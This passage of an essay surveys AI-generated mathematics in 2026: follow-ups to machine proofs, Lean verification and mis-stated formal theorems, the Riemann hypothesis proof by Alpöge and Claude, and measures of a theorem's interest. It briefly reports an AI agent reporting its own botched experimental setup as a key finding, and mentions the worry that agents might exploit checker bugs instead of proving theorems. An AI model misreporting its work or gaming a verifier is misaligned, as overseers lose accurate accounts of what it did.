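Papers that reuse the *method* of the quasi-Riemann proof are better evidence about its ideas, though some change very little. Baiying Liu lowered the limit from 0.875 to about 0.874957 by adjusting the proof's parameters, and proved that the same system of estimates cannot give a lower one. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) added another estimate and reached 0.8748867. These papers show that people can work with the argument, but such small improvements are weak evidence that the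 technique is powerful.

The model's combination of methods has passed the harder test of working beyond the case for which the model first used it. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026) replaces the numbers a + bω with ordinary complex grid points a + bi, and cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones. It reaches only 599/600, but its proof is shorter and easier to read. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a sequel to Baiying Liu's paper, extends the sharper limit of about 0.874957 to other number fields.

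The Find and Project certificate from the original paper on minimum spanning trees was reused within days. Eriksson reported that 944m comparisons are always enough for a network with m links. Zadeh lowered this to 5.824m by combining an adapted version of the certificate with a faster way of shrinking the network. Zadeh also proved that some networks require more than 1.641m comparisons, but this result doesn't count as reuse because it comes from a separate counting argument.

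Another example from the October release is a paper on circuit theory, which has a lemma about logical formulas that leads to a lower limit on the size of circuits with three layers of gates. Xie combined the lemma with older methods to get limits for circuits with any fixed number of layers. The lemma is therefore useful beyond its original purpose, although Xie was deliberately looking for tools to reuse.

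No published paper seems to have used the latent alphabet gadget yet. This is only weak evidence against it, because two months is a short time and even a leading specialist found the construction hard to read. Some of the quick follow-ups to the other proofs had the advantage of starting from clearer explanations. Baiying Liu also had help from AI, using OpenAI's Codex to help search for better limits and Anthropic's Claude to audit the work. This kind of help is well suited to tuning parameters, but to reuse the gadget, someone would probably first have to understand why the noise works and then recognize another problem that needs it.

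## Checking a machine's proof and understanding it

A reader who can't follow a proof can't check it by hand. Lean lets a computer check it, which is how mathematicians could be sure of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its proof appeared, long before anyone could explain the proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is the fact about odd squares again, this time in Lean.

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : ∃ k : ℤ, n = 2 * k + 1) :
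    ∃ m : ℤ, n * n = 2 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement that if n is an integer (ℤ) and there is (∃) an integer k with n = 2k + 1, then there is an integer m with n² = 2m + 1. The last two lines are the proof, which takes k from the assumption, sets m to 2k² + 2k, and uses a command called "ring" to do the algebra.

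Lean turns these commands into a proof term, a longer expression that records every logical step. The term here works like a function. If you give it n, k and evidence that n = 2k + 1, it returns m and evidence that n² = 2m + 1. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term is a proof of the statement. You have to trust the kernel, but not "ring" or the language model that wrote the commands, because their mistakes produce terms that the kernel rejects.

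Every proof also rests on definitions and axioms. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, one of which lets you choose an element from any nonempty collection. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and checking this list is important because someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

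The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that language models became very good at finding them that year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, but Breitner has seen this only when someone asked an agent to try. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, because these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

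### When the formal statement is wrong

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). You might write Fermat's Last Theorem like this:

```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the statement is that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

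That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose you wrote Goldbach's conjecture as

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → n = p + q)
```

The last arrow means "if … then", so the statement only requires numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, n = p + q. Choosing p = 4 always satisfies this because 4 isn't prime, so the statement is trivially true. Replacing the last arrow with ∧, which means "and", gives the real conjecture.

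An expert would quickly notice either slip. But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that needs over 10,000 lines. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which says that a certain list contains every such group. About 5,600 lines define the terms in that theorem, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's proof works. This is reasonable, because a wrong entry would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

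Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main result. OpenAI provided Lean code for 290 of its October theorems, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and released a paper and a Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but readers can't assume that Lean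 has checked the argument in the paper.

### Formalization by machine

People used to formalize proofs by hand. Formalizing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. An old rule of thumb was that each page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours to formalize. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, guesses that a research page takes 20 times as long. At that rate, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken people 132,800 hours, but OpenAI's system did it in 17. Even if research pages were no harder than textbook pages, the system would have been nearly 400 times faster.

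Automatic formalization became practical within about a year. A model reads a paper, writes definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, and revises them in response to error messages. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem this way, but people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. In March 2026 it formalized the result on the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions. As late as May, Google's Thang Luong told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize".

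On September 4, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its system wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, a rate of about one Mathlib every two days. Length is a poor measure of progress because machine-written proofs contain a lot of padding. For example, the 24-dimensional proof shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 when its makers tidied it up.

Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary paper needs far less. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. After the Navier–Stokes announcements, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that mathematicians now also use Lean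 as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow.

### Errors in proofs without Lean

Around 45% of the 722 papers in the October release came with some Lean code, which leaves about 400 without any. OpenAI withdrew three of those 400 because of a sign error.

That is less than 1%, but the share of papers with serious errors may be higher, because the papers had been public for only five weeks when Buzzard reported the withdrawals in mid-November, and specialists had found many of them hard to read. Few of the tested proofs from First Proof's June batch were free of even small errors, but weaker systems wrote those proofs, so the error rate may not apply to the October papers.

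A post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) predicts that people will eventually read the October proofs, repair them where necessary and write clearer versions. Other models do some of this work. When a model gives the mathematician Najib Idrissi a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time. But Idrissi (2026) warns in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that their agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

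### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge, a number theorist and junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows, posted a four-page note and a link to about 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper.

In the note, Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. A timeline that Claude compiled for him begins on October 6, the day of OpenAI's release. Alpöge had recognized that an argument among OpenAI's results was related to a method by Sergei Stepanov, so one machine-made proof contributed to another.

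Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians usually detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute.

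They found one in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates one more repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The chain leads to an upper limit on a sum over primes. A reader's guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), gives the simplest version of the sum. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then let

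G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum covers all n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the sum is about 9.11 and G is about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) has to stay within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.84. At y = 10 this allows a gap of 0.15, and the actual gap is 0.02. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually make the gap far larger than the limit.

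The proof shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where ε can be as small and Y as large as you like. This doesn't establish the limit directly, but a more familiar analytic argument then rules out zeros to the right of the line. By symmetry, there are none to the left either.

Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses. The proof therefore took more than a single prompt, and Claude did more than fill in the details of a human proof.

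The method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of the zeta function that the quasi-Riemann proof covered. Mathematicians already knew that the hypothesis would limit the smallest remainder in Vinogradov's problem to 2(log p)². For a 100-digit prime, this limit is at most about 106,000.

### The checks and the 250,000 pages

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote it, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. It amounts to this:

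```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line first excludes the easy zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to give ζ(1) some value, although mathematicians leave it undefined. The expression "s.re" means the real part of s.

Within a day, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and confirmed with two independent tools that the code proved exactly that statement. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the proof used only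 the three standard axioms and put the chance of an error at about zero, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026).

The communities' certificate mentions only the original hypothesis. The evidence for the generalized version comes from the reader's guide, which records that two independent kernels accepted the complete proof and that all five of its final theorems matched Mathlib's statements.

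Alpöge tried to produce an account in prose, which Claude called a "book", but it passed 250,000 pages. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years. Its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post unreadable "slop", so he released only the Lean code. He expects the argument to become much shorter and intends to write it up properly.

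The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award the Millennium Prize for the proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

### The 940-page human draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a second text appeared that also set out to prove the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo called *The Music of the Primes*. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, described it as "all human, with no AI". The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford improving it before anyone announced it. Nature's headline about AI and human-written proofs refers to these two texts.

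Masullo had worked on the problem for 12 years, 凤凰网 reports. He starts from a formula Alain Connes published in 1998, which connects the zeros with finitely many primes at a time, and tries to extend it to all primes. The last step uses an unusually coarse way of measuring functions. Only zeros in a strip around the critical line should then affect the formula, however narrow the strip is.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. It is therefore not a second proof, at least for now. Its problems do not affect Alpöge's proof, which takes a different approach.

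The episode is also some of the best recent evidence that models can find mistakes in difficult proofs. They helped people find problems within hours in a draft that an expert had been reading for months, though Conrad may already have known about some of them. The episode doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has said how many of the models' objections were false alarms or how many real errors they missed. To measure both, researchers would need to give models a mix of correct proofs and proofs with known errors, without saying which were which. The grader in TCS-Bench usually agreed with experts, but it could compare each attempt with the published proof, which nobody has for a new result.

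### Whether a proof has to be understood

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use in further work. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible, which De Toffoli and Duede call answers rather than solutions.

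They take the aim of understanding from William Thurston, whose 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* argues that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics. They accept that intelligible arguments can fail too. One of their examples is a famous theorem of Thurston's. It contained a major insight, but critics complained that its incomplete proofs were holding up other people's work.

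Part of De Toffoli and Duede's argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* is that a proof lets you check a statement for yourself instead of trusting someone else's word. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

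I don't think trust is where the difference lies.

Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes doing this for all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release without understanding any of them. Someone who does this has to trust the software, but readers of an ordinary paper have to trust the many earlier theorems it cites, which few of them check. For a proof as long as this one, several independent checkers are much more reliable than a human referee.

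The complaint about understanding is harder to answer. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." But Hales values mathematics for its consistency and reliability, and on that view a formal proof already provides what matters most.

People had much the same argument about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and having a computer check them. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, but they came to accept the theorem, and others later formalized it. Their acceptance makes it hard to insist that a person must be able to follow every step before a statement counts as proved. But Thurston thought the controversy came from people's wish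 to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt that it was. Appel and Haken also understood their strategy and left the routine checking to the machine, whereas Claude devised much of the strategy for the Riemann hypothesis.

Many mathematicians expect people to understand the new proof eventually. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results from the same day in order of how "digested" they are. The first, on a simpler model of fluid flow, has a proof that people can read. The second, a stronger version of the Navier–Stokes result, has a clear strategy but needs a properly written paper. The last is the Riemann proof, which Tao thinks will take some time to digest, though he notes that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge about it. Scott Aaronson expects understanding it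 to take years.

There has already been some progress. By the end of the first day, the reader's guide had divided the argument into 14 components and linked them to the Lean code. Number theorists also reconstructed the quasi-Riemann proof within weeks, although a proof is much easier to start on when it has a written paper.

If this work succeeds, mathematicians will have an intelligible proof as well as a logical one, and De Toffoli and Duede's objection will no longer apply to this theorem. But someone still has to do the work, and in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

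### Whether models can explain proofs

Models could do some of this digestion themselves. Idrissi uses them to explain unfamiliar mathematics, and according to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer, Claude produced a better-written version of the Unique Games proof when asked. But the 250,000-page "book" shows that a model can help find a proof and still fail to explain it. An explanation has to leave out most of the steps, so its author has to know which ones matter.

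A convincing explanation isn't enough evidence that a model understands a proof, since a model can write fluently about an argument that is wrong or that differs from the one in the formal proof. Some mismatches are easy to detect. Lean records which lemmas each theorem depends on, so if a model calls a lemma essential and the formal proof never uses it, the model is describing a different argument. Researchers could also ask a model to explain proofs with a deliberate error in a crucial step. A model that understood the argument should get stuck at that step instead of explaining it as fluently as the others.

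The more important test is whether an explanation helps readers understand the proof. Suppose one group of specialists receives a proof and another receives the same proof with a model's explanation. Both groups must say where the proof uses a certain condition, whether the theorem would still hold without it, and how to adapt the method to a related problem. If the second group does better in the same amount of time, they have learned something from the explanation. In another version, suggested by Tim Gowers's proposed measure of a proof's difficulty, a model has to find the shortest list of hints that lets an expert reconstruct the proof.

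The Riemann hypothesis would be a good case to try, because readers could compare a model's explanation of the proof with those number theorists have begun to give. Jack Thorne, for example, spoke about the proof to a packed lecture theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

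## Posing questions, making definitions and building theories

People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Erdős problems long before a model solved any of them. They could ask these questions only because someone had defined the zeta function, unique games and primitive sets. A system that is only given problems doesn't have to pose questions or make definitions.

In his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Tim Gowers distinguished mathematicians who mainly aim to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. He suggested that mathematicians can tell which group they belong to by asking whether they agree more that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most agree with both statements, but not equally.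 Gowers wrote partly to defend the problem-solvers, who he felt had less prestige. His main example of their work was combinatorics, which later became one of the first subjects where language models did well.

The blogger Rado uses the phrase "Math as a Sport" for the popular image of mathematics, in which someone struggles with a problem for years and finally solves it. This image leaves out the theory-building, conjectures and research programmes that problem-solving depends on. For example, the model that refuted the unit-distance conjecture used towers of number fields that theorists had built for other purposes.

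### A definition that made a theorem easy

In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy stated that if a sequence of continuous functions approaches a limit, the limit is continuous too. Roughly, a function is continuous if its graph has no jumps.

The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, all have unbroken curves as graphs. For any x below 1, their values shrink towards 0, but at x = 1 they are always 1. The limit therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, which contradicts Cauchy's statement. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826, using a different example, that the theorem had exceptions.

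This example settles whether Cauchy's theorem is true, and a model that produced it would get full marks. But the example doesn't explain why Cauchy's argument looked right, or when you can rely on the argument.

The powers xⁿ approach their limit at very different speeds at different values of x. You need the 22nd power to get below 0.1 at x = 0.9, the 230th at x = 0.99 and the 2,302nd at x = 0.999. No single power is enough for every x below 1. This suggests a definition. Functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on converge *uniformly* to f if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a single number N such that fₙ(x) is within ε of f(x) for every n ≥ N and every x.

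With this definition, the repaired theorem takes a few lines. Suppose continuous functions converge uniformly to f. Choose n so that fₙ is within ε/3 of f everywhere. Because fₙ is continuous, fₙ(x) and fₙ(y) differ by less than ε/3 when y is close enough to x. Then

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(y)| + |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε

so f has no jump at x.

A good student can find this proof once given the definition, but the definition itself took mathematicians much longer to find. Philipp Seidel and George Stokes published versions of the idea in the late 1840s, more than 20 years after Abel's remark, and Karl Weierstrass later made it a standard tool.

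In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that he considers his second-best result, from his unpublished 2006 preprint on "Garside categories". Its proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory, and he knew the statement was true as soon as he thought of it. Stating it precisely was also easy. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like" this theorem and finding a framework in which to express it.

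Others then took up the framework, including in a 700-page book. Bessis used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, which made his reputation. He now calls the self who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the earlier self who wrote the definitions. Bessis admits that research isn't always like this, and he is judging his own work, but the later uses of his definitions are documented.

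### The delay before a verdict

Reinforcement learning on proofs works because a proof checker or grader soon scores each attempt. No comparable score exists for a definition, whose usefulness may take years to show. The paper in which Bessis used his definition to settle the conjecture appeared in 2015, nine years after the preprint. Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces of any number of dimensions in a lecture in 1854, and Albert Einstein completed the theory of gravity that depends on them in 1915.

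A model's training text also has few examples of plausible definitions that led nowhere, because textbooks mostly contain the concepts that worked and mathematicians seldom publish the ones they dropped. A system needs such examples to learn to tell fruitful definitions from unfruitful ones.

Mathematicians also get feedback without waiting 60 years. A supervisor can tell a student the same afternoon that a question is dull. This judgment is often wrong, but students learn from it. Researchers have been trying for half a century to replace such judgments with something a program can compute.

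### Early programs

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules for modifying concepts and rating how interesting the results were. It arrived at whole numbers, primes and Goldbach's conjecture. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed part of this success to Lisp, the language of AM's programs, because a small random change to a short Lisp program often produced a meaningful mathematical concept.

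In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Graffiti kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in a database and gave a sharper limit than all earlier conjectures for at least one of them. One conjecture it kept was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

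The Ramanujan Machine, which a group at the Technion in Israel described in 2021, looks for formulas that agree numerically with famous constants. One of its finds is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

where both sides are about 3.784. The program checks many digits and leaves the proof to others.

These programs produced statements easily, but selecting the good ones was harder, as a system called HR shows. HR made new concepts from old ones with "production rules". For example, one rule turns "x times z equals y" into "x divides y" by requiring only that a suitable z exists. Another counts the divisors of y. Requiring the count to be 2 gives the primes. The rules provide no reason to prefer 2 to 17, which gives 2¹⁶, 3¹⁶, 5¹⁶ and so on, numbers that few people would want to study.

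### Formulas for interest

One popular measure of a theorem's interest is

length of the proof / length of the statement

If theorems are scored by the length of their proofs relative to their statements, Fermat's Last Theorem scores very high, with a one-line statement and a proof of more than a hundred pages. But so does a sentence giving the millionth decimal digit of pi, which is just as short and takes a long calculation to prove.

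Another measure is surprise. If a language model gives a statement the probability P, its surprise in bits is

−log₂ P

A statement can be hard to predict and still be uninteresting, though one that is easy to predict probably isn't news. Random material is the hardest to predict. If someone picks two 50-digit numbers at random and states their product, the two factors alone carry about 332 bits of surprise, but nobody would want the result.

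You could also count how many later proofs use a theorem. A program that is rewarded for this can prove one trivial lemma and then a thousand trivial theorems that cite it. For a definition, a better version is how much writing it saves:

saving per use × number of uses − length of the definition

If a definition is 20 symbols long and saves 5 symbols each time it is used, four uses make up for its length. A program judged by symbols saved can make a definition look useful by filling its library with repetitive theorems that the definition shortens.

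Direct ratings by people or language models avoid these particular tricks, but they depend on how a result is presented, so a system trained on them may learn to describe dull results in exciting terms.

Instead of choosing a formula by hand, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write many and kept the ones that worked. Their environment, FERMAT, extends HR's approach. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover tries to settle each conjecture. A candidate formula, written as a short Python program, scores the concepts found so far and so determines which ones the system develops next. A run then earns

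R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is 1 if step t produces a concept from a list of well-known ones and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make early finds count for more. The language model writes variations on the formulas whose runs earn the most, much as in AlphaEvolve. From time to time, a language model also picks out useful pieces of successful formulas for later programs to reuse.

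The formulas from this process led to notably more known concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than the hand-written ones did. But the reward only counts concepts on the list, so finding a good new concept adds nothing to it. Tsoukalas and colleagues are in effect assuming that a formula that leads to good known concepts will also lead to good new ones.

### What mathematicians single out

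Few people had checked whether any of these measures agree with mathematicians' judgments. In November 2026, *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared them for the theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It used three signs that people considered a theorem important: the contributors who wrote its file had marked the theorem as a main result, it appeared on a curated list such as Freek Wiedijk's 100 theorems, or it had a name, like Fermat's little theorem. The three resulting groups of theorems overlap very little.

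Each comparison pairs a theorem that people singled out with another from the same subfield that they did not. The table shows how often each measure ranks the singled-out theorem higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth of the earlier results the proof relies on | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
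| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| All features available once the theorem has a proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Those features and the rating together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Later use predicts the labels worst, although it sounds like the most objective test, and adding it to the other features makes practically no difference. The reason may lie more in the labels than in reuse. A main result often comes at the end of a line of work, while the lemmas that everyone uses come near the beginning. So the study measures prominence, and a fruitful definition or lemma needn't be prominent.

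The agreement among mathematicians is more surprising. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights for the features and compared it with weights tailored to each group. On main results, the shared weights rank 75.8% of pairs correctly and the tailored ones 78.3%. Since 50% is chance, the shared weights keep

(75.8 − 50) / (78.3 − 50) = 91%

of the signal. For lists and names, they keep 99% and 98%. They favour theorems whose proofs are deep, draw on several subfields and are long compared with the statement. Algebraists and probabilists, for instance, did not turn out to weight the features differently. Individual authors have stable tastes of their own, but these are small next to what they share.

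An agent could use this but not rely on it, because interesting theorems are rare. Going by Mathlib's total size, only about 1% of its theorems count as main results. If the scores of main results and other theorems follow bell curves with the same spread, about one in ten of the top-scoring 1% would be a main result, which is ten times better than picking at random.

The task for an agent is also harder than the one in the study. Somebody thought every theorem in Mathlib was worth writing down, but most of what a machine can generate would not meet that standard. And once a system optimizes for the features, they stop being useful signs that a theorem is interesting. For example, a theorem that joins a fact about primes to an unrelated fact about knots draws on two subfields without being interesting.

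### Conjectures made with language models

*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes LeanConjecturer, which gives a language model material from Mathlib and asks for new theorem statements. It discards those that Lean can't read and those that a standard automatic tactic can prove. This removes trivial statements but can leave arbitrary ones, since they can also be hard to prove.

*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* introduces HypothesiX, a system in which GPT-5 and an added reasoning layer produced 78 conjectures about the distribution of primes. The number means little by itself, because you could get 78 conjectures by taking Goldbach's conjecture and adding a different condition on one of the two primes each time. The paper requires, among other things, that a conjecture be important enough to start new research, and it acknowledges that judging novelty and importance often still takes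 people.

*PatternMiner* (2026) has better evidence, because mathematicians already cared about the questions. It covers algebraic combinatorics, particularly "positivity" problems, where the aim is to explain why certain numbers are never negative. For example, n!/(k!(n − k)!) looks like a fraction but is always a positive whole number, because it counts the ways to choose k things from n. For harder quantities, mathematicians often see the same pattern without knowing what the numbers count.

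The system uses a language model agent to train small, specialized models on narrow tasks and then study what they have learned. Where a small model seems to have found a pattern, the agent states it as a conjecture and uses mathematical software to look for counterexamples. This produced new results, including an inequality that settles two conjectures by Chen and colleagues. People chose the general problems, partly because each could be made into a specific conjecture in many ways, and the agent formulated the specific conjectures. Settling the two published conjectures, however, was ordinary problem-solving.

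### Noam Brown's statement

When OpenAI published its ten results in August 2026, Noam Brown wrote that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted by Alberto in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge). The remark deserves some weight because Brown was playing down his own company's success. But OpenAI had been trying to solve open problems in that project, so the remark doesn't show what Astra would do if someone asked it for conjectures.

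A month later, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quoted a different opinion about another model. An unreleased version of Claude had greatly improved on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said this showed that AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research" and not only of solving specific problems that people give it. The Riemann hypothesis is not a very original choice of subject, but a researcher still has to decide which partial result to aim for, which is a small case of posing a question.

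Together with *PatternMiner*, this makes the second half of Brown's statement look out of date, at least for specific conjectures within a field that people have chosen. The first half has held up better. Xie found no new foundational theory in the part of the October release that he examined, and nobody has named a branch of mathematics that a model started, though four months is a very short time for a new branch to become recognizable.

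### Research tasks outside mathematics

Epoch AI tests models on work from its own office, including planning research and picking out what matters in the results. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones, such as those requiring judgment or picking up patterns from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

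In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models in a further round of tests met the standard for employees either. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch AI's index of overall capability.

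Only part of this carries over to mathematics. Astra's mistake about the failed runs resembles a false lemma, which a proof checker would catch. But Lean accepts pointless theorems as well as deep ones, so it doesn't help decide which of fifty true statements is the key finding. Many conjectures begin with a pattern in examples, and finding one is a very different skill from designing a chart in Epoch AI's usual style, which was one of the tasks. The tasks were few and concerned trends in AI, so they are at most a hint about how models would choose mathematical questions.

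A much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, had a similar result. The agents wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, concludes that the results support, with qualifications, a common view that agents are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding new insights. The laboratories chose the research topics, so these agents were not completely free either.

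### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test of whether a system can create a theory. The test, described in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, is to train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did by 1915. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis considers solving an equation or a conjecture insufficient and wants to see groundbreaking conjectures.

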